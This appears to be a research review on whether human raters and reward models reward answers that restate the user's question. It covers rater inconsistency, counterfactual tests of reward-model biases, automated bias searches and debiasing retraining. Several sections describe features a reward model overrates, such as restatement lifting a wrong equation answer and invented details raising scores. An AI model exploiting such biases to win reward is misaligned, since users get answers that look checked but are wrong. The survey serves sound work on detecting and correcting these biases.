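The Bradley-Terry formula converts people's 62.9% preference for answers with fewer severe errors into a reward of 0.53, and their 52.5% preference for answers with fewer moderate errors into 0.10. If the invented reward of 0.49 for restatement were real, it would nearly cancel the first advantage and easily outweigh the second. GPT-4-Turbo also identified the errors for this analysis, so the figures in its column may overstate how well its preferences track them.

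The answers in these votes came from 2023 models and contained 0.59 severe errors on average, far more than a user would expect today. With better models, raters probably choose more often between two answers that are both broadly right. Style can then influence the vote more, and any remaining mistake is likely to be harder to spot. The newer Arena votes in Movva and colleagues' analysis are consistent with this, since formatting had a large effect, but the analysis filtered out the questions on which comparing errors would be most useful.

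### When the answer gets the question wrong

When an answer restates the question and gets the railcard's terms wrong, raters can spot the misreading, but only if they compare the answer with the question. This is the strongest argument that restatement helps people check answers.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how much different errors affect raters' overall scores. They asked one group of raters to mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts, mostly written by language models, and another group to score the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked. One kind of error, "inconsistency", meant misrepresenting or changing information from the request. Inconsistency and factual errors both lowered the overall score, but much less than refusing to answer did.

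In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make the models write more or less assertively, and in simpler or more complex language. They annotated 300 examples themselves as a standard for comparison. The hired raters missed factual errors and inconsistencies, and missed more when the answer sounded assertive. The raters reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers counted fewer.

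The raters also judged assertive and complex answers to be less repetitive than they were. So even when a rating form treats repetition as a fault, a confident tone can lead raters to miss some of it.

Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a quick impression that affects how they judge the details. In a check that supports this, they showed raters an answer that the same model had written to a different request. Raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, although a statement can be irrelevant without being false. If restating the question creates a good first impression, it could likewise make the rest of the answer look more accurate. However, Hosking and colleagues varied assertiveness and complexity, so their results don't show whether restating has a similar effect. The models they used are also several generations old.

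### What raters look at

A later study, *Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), recorded what raters do before they choose. Raters saw only blurred text until they moved the mouse over it, so the cursor's path showed roughly what they were reading. The study recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and each judged ten pairs from the "helpful" half of HH-RLHF. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs.

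In 54% of trials, the rater went back to something after moving on from it. (A visit had to last at least a second to count.) The figures for each part of the screen were:

| Part | Share of trials in which raters went back to it |
|---|---|
| The answer they chose | 38.4% |
| The answer they rejected | 25.4% |
| The user's prompt | 26.1% |

In about three quarters of trials, raters read the prompt once and never returned to it. The prompts averaged 84 words, which is probably too long to remember in full. These raters may find a restated question helpful because it reminds them of the prompt's conditions as they judge the answer, but they are also less likely to notice if the restatement has changed one. When raters did reread, 74% of them finished on the answer they chose, which looks more like confirming a decision than searching for reasons against it.

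Raters also skipped more words toward the end of an answer, especially in the answer they rejected. De Langis and colleagues conclude that people often decide partway through. Nearly every rater would therefore see an opening restatement, but fewer would see a closing summary. Treating the two as one habit is risky because raters could reward the restatement and barely see the summary.

Raters who reread agreed with each other more often. Those who went back and forth between the two answers agreed less, as did those who read more slowly, perhaps because they had a hard pair in front of them. This doesn't show that rereading makes judgments more accurate, because two people can reread a fluent wrong answer and both choose it, and the study had no independent record of which answers were right. Overall agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected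 by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Using the mouse slowed raters down, and several people complained about it in a pilot, so ordinary raters may skim even more.

### Whether a choice is stable

Suppose a rater picks the restated answer. Would she pick it again tomorrow, and could she say why she picked it today?

Raters' explanations of their choices may be unreliable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used a method from psychology in which the experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and then explained each choice on a new page. Four times per person, that page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that labeled it as their selection. They did not report 91% of the swaps.

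Many participants went on to defend the wrong answer. One had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, which connected the name with Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

This counts against settling the question by asking raters whether they liked having their question repeated. They might well point to the restatement because it is there on the page. But Wu's participants chose with both answers in view and explained their choice with only one in view, after the answers had been swapped. Companies don't make that swap, so the result doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong. Some participants also noticed more than they reported, since 40% showed some sign of awareness during or after the task.

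Repeated ratings test the stability of a rater's scores more directly. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) searched PRISM for cases in which one person had scored nearly identical exchanges on a 100-point scale. In 136 of the 683 pairs (about 20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

One of the exact repeats with a large gap between scores is an answer that only repeats the user's prompt word for word, which is pure question restatement and useless. The same person scored it 1 one time and 47 another. Ghafouri and colleagues take the 1 as correct and the 47 as a sign of careless reading, which seems right. This single case shows that an answer that only repeats the prompt can sometimes get a middling score, but not that people like such answers.

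Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 of these exact repeats. They judged that the rater had no real opinion in 57% of them and had formed one on the spot in 32%. They had selected these cases for large disagreements, so the percentages don't describe typical ratings. Four fifths of the near-identical pairs received similar scores.

Instability on its own would not favor restatement. Suppose that attentive raters choose the restated answer with probability $p$, and that a share $s$ of all choices are coin flips. The data will then show a preference of

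$$(1-s)\,p + \frac{s}{2}$$

With $p = 0.62$ and $s = 0.3$, this is 58.4%, and the fitted reward for restatement falls from 0.49 to 0.34. Coin flips also shrink the reward for correctness, and a developer can average them out by asking more people. But if unsure raters instead choose whichever answer sounds more attentive, asking more people with the same habit would only measure that habit more precisely.

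Two right answers that differ only in a restated question are about as close as a pair can be, and Wu found that labeling errors in close pairs do the most damage. When he trained reward models on HH-RLHF with 30% of the labels reversed, the reward signal stayed largely intact if the reversed labels came from the clearest pairs but was nearly destroyed if they came from the closest. When he reversed half the labels at random, so that they carried no information, the reward model's scores still rose with answer length, and more strongly than after training on clean labels. A reward model can therefore favor long answers for reasons unrelated to its raters' choices.

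### What companies tell raters

Instructions could override some of these preferences. OpenAI's 2022 rule against repeating the question comes from its instructions for final evaluations, so it is unclear how much the rule affected training. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the instructions changed during the project. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labeled the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness in the final evaluations.

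The guidelines also tell raters to ask, in borderline cases, which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. This test may instead favor restating the question. People who serve customers often repeat a request to show that they have understood it, and a rater who pictures one could easily prefer an answer that does the same. The rating form shown in the paper has boxes for failing to follow the instruction and for giving harmful advice, among other faults, but none for repetition.

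Hosking and colleagues asked about repetition, but they defined it only as repeated list items and phrases that an answer uses repeatedly. An answer that opened by paraphrasing the request and never repeated itself would not count as repetitive. One company's rule from 2022 and one research team's definition are little evidence of what raters are told today.

### The comparison that would settle it

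None of these studies showed raters the same answer with and without a restated question. The indirect evidence is thin and mixed. Raters have rewarded length more than they punished redundancy, which favors restatement, but in several datasets they have also rewarded direct answers, which may count against it. The premise that human raters prefer restated answers is therefore plausible but unproven.

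The missing experiment would be small. If people choose the restated version 62% of the time, about 135 independent choices would give an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5% significance level. A weaker preference of 55% would take about 780. Raters would need to see some pairs in which both versions are right and others in which both are wrong, because a preference for restatement does more harm if it is just as strong when the answer is wrong. A third version, with the same number of extra words but no restatement, would show whether raters were rewarding the repeated question or only the length.

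## What reward models and automated judges reward

The evidence on reward models is more direct than the evidence on people, although little of it comes from research designed to study restatement. Showing people the same answer with and without a restated question takes time and money, but a researcher can edit an answer and rescore it with a reward model within seconds. A counterfactual rewrite adds or removes one feature and leaves the rest of the answer alone. If nothing else changed, that feature must have caused any change in the score.

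*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes an early test of whether automated judges, which are models that compare answers in place of human raters, reward redundancy. The researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the new list in front of the old one. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each judged the repetitive version better in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. These models are now several generations old, but the gap between them suggests that a judge can work well without rewarding redundancy.

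### Adding a feature, then taking it away

The most direct tests so far come from He and colleagues, who identified "contextual mirroring" as a habit that a reward model might be rewarding. They start with two answers to the same question and a reward model's scores for them. A language model they call the explainer then suggests features that could account for the difference in scores, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it."

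Each suggestion goes through a test in two directions. A model first confirms that the higher-scored answer has the feature and that the lower-scored one has much less of it, or none. A rewriting model then adds the feature to the lower-scored answer and removes it from the higher-scored one, with instructions to leave everything else alone, including mistakes. Finally, the reward model scores both edited answers. If $y^L$ and $y^H$ are the lower- and higher-scored answers and $m$ is the feature, the suggestion passes when

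$$r(y^L_{+m}) > r(y^L) \quad \text{and} \quad r(y^H_{-m}) < r(y^H)$$

Testing both the addition and the removal of a feature guards against mistaking the effect of rewriting for the effect of the feature. The rewriting model leaves traces of its own style, and if the reward model scores that style higher, adding any feature will seem to raise the score. Removing a feature also takes a rewrite, so the same bias would push the score up, whereas removing a rewarded feature should lower it.

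Length is harder to rule out as an explanation. Adding a restatement makes an answer longer and removing it makes the answer shorter, so a reward model that favored longer answers would appear to reward restatement in both tests. Ruling this out would require a length-matched third version of the answer, as would the missing experiment on human raters.

He and colleagues used the test results to train the explainer to favor suggestions that passed. They then tried it on 300 new pairs of answers, with three suggestions for each pair. Between 38% and 48% of the suggestions passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the language model used as the explainer. With GPT-4o, which didn't have this training, 35% to 38% passed. Passing is fairly easy, because any movement in the right direction counts, however small. If edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of suggestions would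 pass both tests.

### A wrong equation with a high score

One of their worked examples tests question restatement. A user asks for the solution of $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$, which simplifies to $2v + 2 = 0$, so $v = -1$. Both responses are wrong. RM-Mistral-7B gives 2.391 to the one that answers $v = 4$ with a stated confidence of 95% and no working, and 4.812 to the one that restates the equation, works through it in two steps and concludes that $v = 24$.

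The explainer suggested three features to account for the difference, and all three passed both tests:

| Feature | Change when added to "v = 4" | Change when removed from "v = 24" |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the solution step by step | +1.312 | −3.586 |
| Simplifies each step before the next | +0.797 | −1.000 |
| Restates the equation before solving it | +0.719 | −0.469 |

The preferred answer is easy to check. It ends by repeating the equation and the result in one sentence, so a reader can put 24 in place of $v$ without looking back at the question:

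$$2(24) - 24 + 26 = 48 - 24 + 26 = 50$$

The result should be 0. A reader who checks the working instead will find the mistake in the first step. The answer adds 24 to both sides, which is allowed and leaves $2v + 26 = 24$. But it then gives $2v = 48$, which drops the 26 on the left and doubles the 24 on the right.

This answer was checkable, wrong and still rewarded for its restatement. The working earned even more, although it contains the mistake.

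If we read the scores on the Bradley-Terry scale, a gain of 0.719 means that the restated version would win about 67% of comparisons with the plain one. The loss of 0.469 corresponds to losing about 62%. The reward of 0.49 in the earlier invented example is therefore realistic, at least for this reward model and question.

One pair can't establish a typical size, though, especially since He and colleagues printed examples in which every suggestion passed. Restating the equation didn't decide the ranking. With the restatement added to "v = 4" and removed from "v = 24", the scores would be 3.110 and 4.343, so "v = 24" would still score higher. Because both answers are wrong, the example doesn't show whether restatement would lift a wrong answer above a right one.

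A second example uses a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B. The user supplies the statement "FM systems are used for entertainment" (FM systems transmit sound by radio) and asks what people use for entertainment. The higher-scored answer begins with an explicit reference, "According to the statement", then repeats the statement and names FM systems. Deleting only the four opening words lowered its score from 2.266 to 0.863.

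Adding the same words to the other answer raised its score by 1.199, but that edit also corrected "FM system" to "FM systems", so some of the gain may come from the better grammar. The deletion is a cleaner test, and it suggests that this reward model scores an answer higher for referring to the source, even when the source is one short sentence the user just typed.

### Contextual mirroring, and whether people object to it

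The equation example shows that a reward model can reward restatement. To call this a bias, we need reason to think that people wouldn't want restatement rewarded. He and colleagues looked for one by comparing the reward model's choices with human choices.

They sampled 50 pairs of answers scored by RM-Mistral-7B and had the explainer suggest features for each pair. They kept a feature only if it passed both tests and came from a pair where the reward model's preference differed from the human label. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered the remaining features into six biases, including contextual mirroring and "verbosity padding", which is close to pure redundancy. In their example of padding, an answer gives an expected accuracy of around 70%, then repeats it after "In other words".

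This is decent evidence that the reward model rewards mirroring in at least some answers. It's weaker evidence that people object to mirroring, because the human label applies to the whole answer. Suppose a rater rejected a mirrored answer because it contained a false claim, but the reward model preferred that answer. If removing the mirroring lowered the model's score, mirroring would count as a bias, even though the rater may not have objected to it.

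The filter also discards every pair on which people and the reward model agreed. If people liked mirroring as much as the reward model did, the analysis would exclude the pairs that showed it. The analysis starts with only 50 pairs, and a reward model that agreed with people on 70% of them would leave 15 from which to identify all six biases. He and colleagues give no score change for mirroring as a whole, so the evidence that the bias exists is stronger than the evidence of how large it is.

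### Summaries at the end, answers at the start

In a separate analysis, He and colleagues listed more generally what RM-Mistral-7B rewards, without comparing it with human choices. They used 100 new pairs, 80 from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and 20 from two collections designed to expose biases in reward models. The explainer generated candidate features for each pair, and other models grouped and condensed them into 15 general preferences.

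He and colleagues list "closing synthesis", a preference for answers that end by briefly restating the main point, which is a familiar form of redundancy. But they also list "direct task-focused answering", a preference for plain, upfront answers with little commentary. A third entry describes padding that looks substantial but adds little new information, and they say the model favors it only sometimes.

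An answer can give its result in the first line and again in a closing summary, but an opening restatement of the question delays the result. If this reward model does prefer both direct answers and closing summaries, it may treat an opening restatement quite differently from a closing summary. Earlier evidence suggested that human raters may do the same, since they are more likely to see the beginning of an answer than the end.

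Making an answer more direct can also make it redundant. When a user asked why cattle can fly, one answer gave a muddled description of the animals before saying that they can't naturally fly. The rewriting model added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front and left the rest unchanged, so the answer made its point twice. Its score rose from 0.297 to 3.031. The original had said that cattle have "wings or the ability to fly", so the new sentence may have raised the score by making the answer clearer and more accurate.

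The general list is less well supported than the equation example because the procedure for compiling it doesn't include the two-way test. The trained explainers' suggestions for RM-Mistral-7B pass that test only 43% to 45% of the time. "Closing synthesis" is therefore a plausible summary of what the explainer noticed, but researchers would still need to remove closing summaries from a range of answers to confirm it.

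### Where models and people disagree

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) edited answers to vary five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. They then had both models and people judge the results. They used 100 questions for each feature, and three people judged each pair of answers. The models were four reward models and three automated judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

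To control for the rewriter's style, they had a language model rewrite each answer twice. The first rewrite strengthened the feature, for example by making the answer longer, and the second removed it from that version. They compared the two rewrites, not the first rewrite and the original, so that both texts would have the language model's style.

The models chose the version with list formatting 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, they disagreed with the majority of the human judges in 39.4% of cases. Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how the amount of a feature correlated with each choice, and found an average correlation of +0.36 for the reward model and −0.12 for people. On average, the reward model clearly favored these features, while people slightly disfavored them.

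A reward model's preference can therefore be much stronger than the human preference behind it. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, when only one answer had list formatting, people chose it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. Yet on the edited answers, reward models and people disagreed about jargon more than half the time. A slight human preference for restated questions could grow in the same way, or a reward model could learn to favor restatement because of something else that accompanies it in the training data.

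Restatement is not one of the five features. Length comes closest, and Bharadwaj and colleagues describe lengthening an answer "with redundant phrases". But their printed example also adds information, turning a short sentence on the benefits of exercise into a long one that recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the hormone cortisol. A judge who chose the longer version might have wanted those details.

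Whether a reward model prefers longer or shorter answers also depends on the model. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer (184 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). They measured how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one, with and without the padding.

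An older reward model based on DeBERTa did much better when the correct answer was padded, which means it was rewarding length. Several newer ones did worse, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer higher than a long right one. Fein and colleagues think developers overcorrected when they selected training data to remove the old preference for length. The padding was about 300 words, far more than it takes to restate a question, so these models might still reward one extra sentence. But it isn't safe to assume that every current reward model rewards redundancy because older ones did.

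### Searches that turned up other habits

Researchers can also search for the features a reward model rewards without deciding in advance which ones to test. If restating the question earned a large reward everywhere, we might expect such a search to find it.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, searched for biases in one leading reward model, Skywork-V2-8B. A language model proposed features that might earn a reward, based on sampled answers and their scores. Other models then produced versions of each answer with and without the feature. The search kept the most promising candidates, generated variations on them and repeated the process. A feature counted as a bias if it raised the reward model's score on average while an automated judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred answers without it.

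Across 20 topics, 17 candidates reached the final test and 10 held up on new questions. None of the 17 was question restatement. They included ending with "Hope this helps!", putting three spaces between words and claiming to have searched for information. Some repetition even lowered the score. In an early round, repeated or doubled words cost an answer 0.76 points on average, and the judge never preferred the version that had them. (Doubled words look like typing errors, so this says little about paraphrase.)

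Another candidate resembled explicit reference. In the search, the reward model appeared to give higher scores to answers about events that never happened when they included a brief quotation attributed to a named official, with no citation. Wang and colleagues then tested invented details in general. Adding specific, subtly false information about the fictitious event raised the score by 2.52 points on average, although the judge preferred those answers only 15.6% of the time. Such details make an answer look checkable, but a reader who checked them would find no support for them.

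Restatement may be missing from the list because the reward model doesn't reward it or because the language model never proposed it. The search would also have discarded restatement if Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge, favored it too, because a feature counted as a bias only if the judge and the reward model disagreed about it. The topics matter too. In a check on formatting, the reward model favored lists when users asked for how-to guides but not across a broad mixture of questions. A search focused on political opinions and TikTok ideas could easily miss a preference for restating the conditions of an arithmetic problem.

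*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGO, an OpenAI method that tries to put a reward model's preferences into words. ARGO trains a language model to write grading rubrics. An automated judge follows each rubric to compare pairs of answers, and the rubric earns a reward based on how closely the judge's choices match the reward model's. Over many rounds, the rubrics imitate the reward model's preferences more closely.

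They applied this to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of ordinary users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The first category in the ordinary users' rubric is relevance and directness. Under this rubric, concrete content such as code, lists and steps counts in an answer's favor "even if minor inaccuracies", and the reward model may penalize wordy answers when a direct fix is clear. The experts' rubric favors the exact answer requested, at a proportionate length and with few extras. None of the published excerpts mentions restating the question or ending with a summary, but the emphasis on directness counts somewhat against both.

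ARGO doesn't edit any answers, so it can't show that directness causes a higher score. The reward model might be responding to something else that tends to accompany directness. The rubrics also miss a good deal. For the ordinary users' reward model, the judge's choices matched the reward model's in about 76% of new pairs, compared with half for guessing. A modest reward for restatement could explain some of the mismatches, or a broad heading such as "clarity and structure" could already cover it.

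### Phrases in the data and features inside the model

The least direct evidence of how reward models behave comes from the datasets that researchers use to train or test them. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model suggest surface patterns in text and write a short program to test for each one. They ran these programs on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which each question comes with preferred and rejected answers.

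In the mathematics questions, the strongest pattern was the opener "let me help you solve this step by step". Answers that contained it had 22.7 times the odds of being preferred, and 86% of them were preferred. The opener restates the request to solve the problem but doesn't repeat any of the figures. In the benchmark's Focus section, "In summary," was associated with rejected answers, with an odds ratio of 4.94, and 92% of the answers that used it were rejected.

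Ravuru and Srivastava overstate the mathematics result when they describe it as rewarding a didactic opener "over correctness". They didn't test a reward model on these data, and the preferred answer to a mathematics question is supposed to be the correct one. One of the models that supplied the answers may have been good at mathematics and used that opener often. The phrase may also be rare. The method accepts patterns that occur as few as five times, and six preferred answers out of seven would give the same 86%. Likewise, "In summary," may be associated with rejection because it tends to appear in long answers, and answers of more than 300 words were much more likely to be rejected.

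Their own experiments on other tasks show that a pattern can be obvious in a dataset without a model relying on it. They found strong word patterns in the data for classifiers that judge whether a film review is positive or negative, then edited 13 of those patterns out of the text. None of the 13 edits had a significant effect on the classifier's prediction.

At the other extreme, researchers can look inside the reward model. Movva and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to describe the differences between answers. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build one into the reward model itself. It turns the model's internal activity at the end of an answer into a long list of features, most of them zero for any given answer. The reward is then a weighted sum:

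$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. If one feature represented restatement, a developer could see exactly how much it added to any score and remove that contribution by setting its weight to zero. Zhang and colleagues similarly changed the weights of features related to safety, which shifted the rewards on the safety examples and had little effect on the others.

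The arithmetic is exact, but the meaning of each feature is a guess by GPT-4o, based on pieces of text that activate the feature. It describes one feature with a positive weight as calculation and programming. Two of the three printed examples end by announcing a final answer, as in "Therefore, the answer is", so the feature might partly respond to that phrase. Counterfactual rewrites that add or remove the phrase would show whether it does.

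### Training a preference out

Once developers know that a reward model has an unwanted preference, they can retrain it. He and colleagues took pairs of answers that people had already compared and had GPT-4o add one of the six biases to the rejected answer, keeping the original human choice. Another GPT-4o call checked that the chosen answer was still better and didn't have the bias. For RM-Mistral-7B, this produced 775 pairs, which they mixed with an equal number of ordinary pairs. For comparison, they trained each reward model on the same total number of pairs, all ordinary.

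| Reward model | Extra training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | None | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| | With edited pairs | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | None | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| | With edited pairs | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | None | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
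| | Ordinary pairs | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| | With edited pairs | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

The first two benchmarks test resistance to superficial features, and JudgeBench tests general ability to pick the better answer. Higher is better on all three. The edited pairs helped, but ordinary training accounts for 6.0 of the 8.5 points RM-Mistral-7B gained on RewardHackBench. The edited pairs helped more on JudgeBiasBench. Skywork, the newest of the three models, hardly changed. These totals combine many kinds of bias, so we can't tell from them whether the reward for contextual mirroring itself went down.

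Training on the edited pairs can overcorrect, because they put the bias only in the worse answer. Let $s$ be the reward model's score advantage for the chosen answer before the edit, and $b$ the reward it gives for restating the question. The edit cuts the advantage to $s - b$. Training favors a larger advantage, and lowering $b$ always increases it, even below zero, so the reward model can end up penalizing restatement. The ordinary pairs in the mixture limit this only to the extent that they contain good answers that restate the question.

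Bharadwaj and colleagues used similar training, with mixed results. Disagreement between their reward models and people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, with the largest drops for vagueness and jargon. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. They attribute these increases to overcorrection, since the original reward models had not favored these two features more than people did.

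Fein and colleagues correct for length without retraining the reward model. They average the model's internal activity over padded answers and over concise ones, and take the difference as a direction that represents length. They then subtract that direction from the model's activity when it scores answers. When they used the corrected reward models to pick the best of 64 answers to school mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and the link between length and reward nearly disappeared. The same approach didn't work for agreement with the user, because removing the reward for agreeing with false suggestions also weakened the reward for agreeing with true ones.

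Restatement could resemble either of these. If the reward model represents it separately, developers could remove the reward for it with little harm to other habits. If the model represents it together with useful habits, such as tying a claim to a figure in the question, removing the reward for restatement would also weaken those habits. Retraining would need more varied pairs of answers than researchers have used so far, including some in which the better answer restates the question and the worse one does not.

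## What reading research says about repetition and explicit reference

Restatement might help people who read the answers even if reward models score it highly for bad reasons. Psychologists have studied repetition in ordinary prose since the 1970s. Most of their experiments measure how quickly people read or how much they remember. In a few, the researchers plant errors in a text and count how many readers notice, which is much closer to checking.

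### How a repeated term saves an inference

Kintsch and van Dijk (1978), in *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production*, treat a text as a list of propositions. Each has a predicate, such as a verb, and arguments, the things the predicate relates. "A railcard takes a third off every ticket" has the arguments RAILCARD, THIRD and TICKET. Two propositions overlap if they share an argument, so "Each ticket costs £12" overlaps with the railcard sentence because both have the argument TICKET.

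Readers can hold only a few propositions in mind, so the model works through a text in small chunks:

1. The reader keeps a few earlier propositions in short-term memory and takes in the next chunk.
2. If the chunk shares an argument with anything in short-term memory, she connects the two and reads on.
3. If it doesn't, she searches everything else she has read, by remembering it or by looking back.
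4. If the search fails, she infers a proposition that would connect the chunk to the rest.

Repeating a term spares the reader the effort of the search and the inference. Suppose an answer has two paragraphs on the terms of the railcard, followed by "That leaves £12." The £18 fare has probably dropped out of the reader's short-term memory, so she has to look back for it. "A third off the £18 fare you gave leaves £12" gives her the fare in the same sentence as the result. Repeating the fare in the first line of the answer saves her much less effort, because she has only just typed it.

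Clark and Haviland (1977), in *Comprehension and the Given-New Contract*, add that sentences usually mark which part the listener should already know. In "The beer was warm," the given part is a particular beer, and the new part is that it was warm. The listener separates the two parts, searches memory for what the given part refers to, and attaches the new part to it.

Their first experiment timed 16 people as they read such sentences. After "Horace got some beer out of the car", the readers took 835 milliseconds on average to understand sentences like "The beer was warm". After "Horace got some picnic supplies out of the car", they took 1,016 milliseconds, because they first had to work out that the supplies included beer.

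The word "beer" appeared twice in the faster pair, so repetition alone might have sped people up. Clark and Haviland therefore ran the experiment again with "Horace was especially fond of beer" as the slower opening. Both pairs now repeated the word, but only one introduced any actual beer. People took 1,031 milliseconds with that pair and 1,168 with the other, so repeating the word didn't replace having a definite thing to attach the new fact to.

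This partly supports separating explicit reference from other restatement. "The £18 fare you gave" points the reader to one figure. An answer that often repeats "tickets" and "discount" has a lot of word overlap, but the reader may still have to work out which ticket and which discount it means.

Supplying missing links also helps people remember a text. Britton and Gülgöz (1991), in *Using Kintsch's Computational Model to Improve Instructional Text*, used the model to find the places in a 1,000-word text where a reader would have to make an inference, then rewrote each one. In an experiment with 170 undergraduates, people recalled much more of the rewritten text than of the original. But people can remember a text without judging whether it's right, and a clearer version of a wrong text might only help them remember the mistake.

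### Inferences that cover for a mistake

When a link is missing, readers tend to supply one that makes the text sensible. Clark and Haviland give the example "John is a Democrat. Bill is honest too." The word "too" makes sense only if John is honest, so the listener concludes that the speaker thinks Democrats are honest, though nobody has said so.

A reader can also fill in missing links when an answer is wrong. Given "The railcard takes a third off every ticket. Together that is £66", she may assume that some reasonable calculation connects the two sentences. Showing the steps leaves her less to fill in. This is probably the best reason to expect explicit links to help with checking, although the experiments on beer and recall didn't include any wrong answers.

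Clark and Haviland build on the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that listeners expect a speaker to be relevant and to say no more than necessary. The user already knows that the railcard covers every ticket, so if the answer restates this, she may conclude that the calculation used it, since there would otherwise be little reason to mention it. That conclusion is often fair when the speaker is a person, but a model may repeat conditions whether or not it used them.

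### When repetition gets in the way

Gordon, Grosz and Gilliom (1993) found that people read a sentence more slowly when it repeated the name of the person already at the center of the passage than when it used a pronoun. Psychologists call this the repeated-name penalty. In "Susan gave Betsy a hamster. Susan reminded her to feed it," the second "Susan" sounds as if it might introduce somebody else. The penalty applies while the person is still in focus. Once the passage has moved on, a pronoun becomes ambiguous and the name is useful again. The same is probably true of the fare and the railcard, so a restatement would work better in the middle of a long answer than at the beginning.

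Chandler and Sweller (1991) found that repetition can also hinder learning. When students could understand a diagram by itself, adding text that described the same thing made them learn less. They attribute this redundancy effect to limited working memory, since learners have to process the extra text before they can tell that they don't need it. Reading one repeated sentence must take little extra effort, though, and a diagram with a caption is rather different from a sentence that appears twice.

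A better-known exception concerns readers who already know the subject. Editing Research's *How less clarity could improve active processing* (2022) summarizes a study by McNamara, Kintsch, Songer and Kintsch (1996), who compared more and less explicit versions of a text. Readers who knew little did better with the more explicit version, but on questions that tested deeper understanding, knowledgeable readers did better with the less explicit one, apparently because they had to make the connections themselves. This is called the reverse cohesion effect, where cohesion means how explicitly a text connects its sentences.

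The effect suggests a case for the bare answer, because a reader who wants to check it has to do the sum herself. If the answer explains the problem step by step, she may just follow along. But the students in these experiments were preparing for a test, and their texts were accurate. Someone who asks a chatbot about train fares can believe the £66 without checking it.

### Contradictions in plain sight

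Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, tested whether readers notice errors when they are looking for them. They told 94 students that some texts contained contradictions and asked them to find the contradictions, which were always between the last two sentences. Some students read a single paragraph, while others read the same paragraph after two introductory ones.

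One text describes how Americans' political opinions keep changing, then ends by offering an explanation for "this stability", as if the text had already established it. In another version, the last sentence says that confusion keeps people out of politics, "thus stabilizing political opinions". This contradicts the text in the same way, but presents the stability as new information.

After each text, students rated their understanding from 1 to 4. Glenberg and colleagues counted an "illusion of knowing" whenever a student missed the contradiction and chose 3 or 4. Their counts give these rates:

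| Text | False part presented as | Missed the contradiction | Missed it and felt they understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | Given | 11% | 6% |
| One paragraph | New | 32% | 15% |
| Three paragraphs | Given | 36% | 23% |
| Three paragraphs | New | 62% | 51% |

Each student also read a sound text, so it is possible to work out how well they discriminated. Students who read one paragraph reported a contradiction in the last two sentences of 15% of the sound texts, and those who read three did so in 19%. Counting every other text as accepted, $d'$ for the "given" contradictions falls from about 2.3 with one paragraph to about 1.2 with three. The longer texts made students worse at telling sound endings from contradictory ones. (The sound texts ended in nearly the same words as the "given" versions, so the same calculation would be less fair to the "new" ones.)

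This is a reason to be wary of padding, because the contradictory sentences were still side by side and the students could reread them. But the introductions added two whole paragraphs, and a one-sentence restatement might do no harm. Glenberg and colleagues also suspected that an introduction could help readers preparing for an essay, because they would be trying to fit the whole text together.

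Their explanation for the other difference fits the given-new account. "This stability" prompts the reader to look for stability the text has already mentioned. She finds only change and notices the problem. With "thus stabilizing political opinions", she has no reason to look back, so she adds the claim to what she knows. If this is right, explicit reference should help people catch some errors, such as a miscopied fare.

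### Checking the new part and trusting the rest

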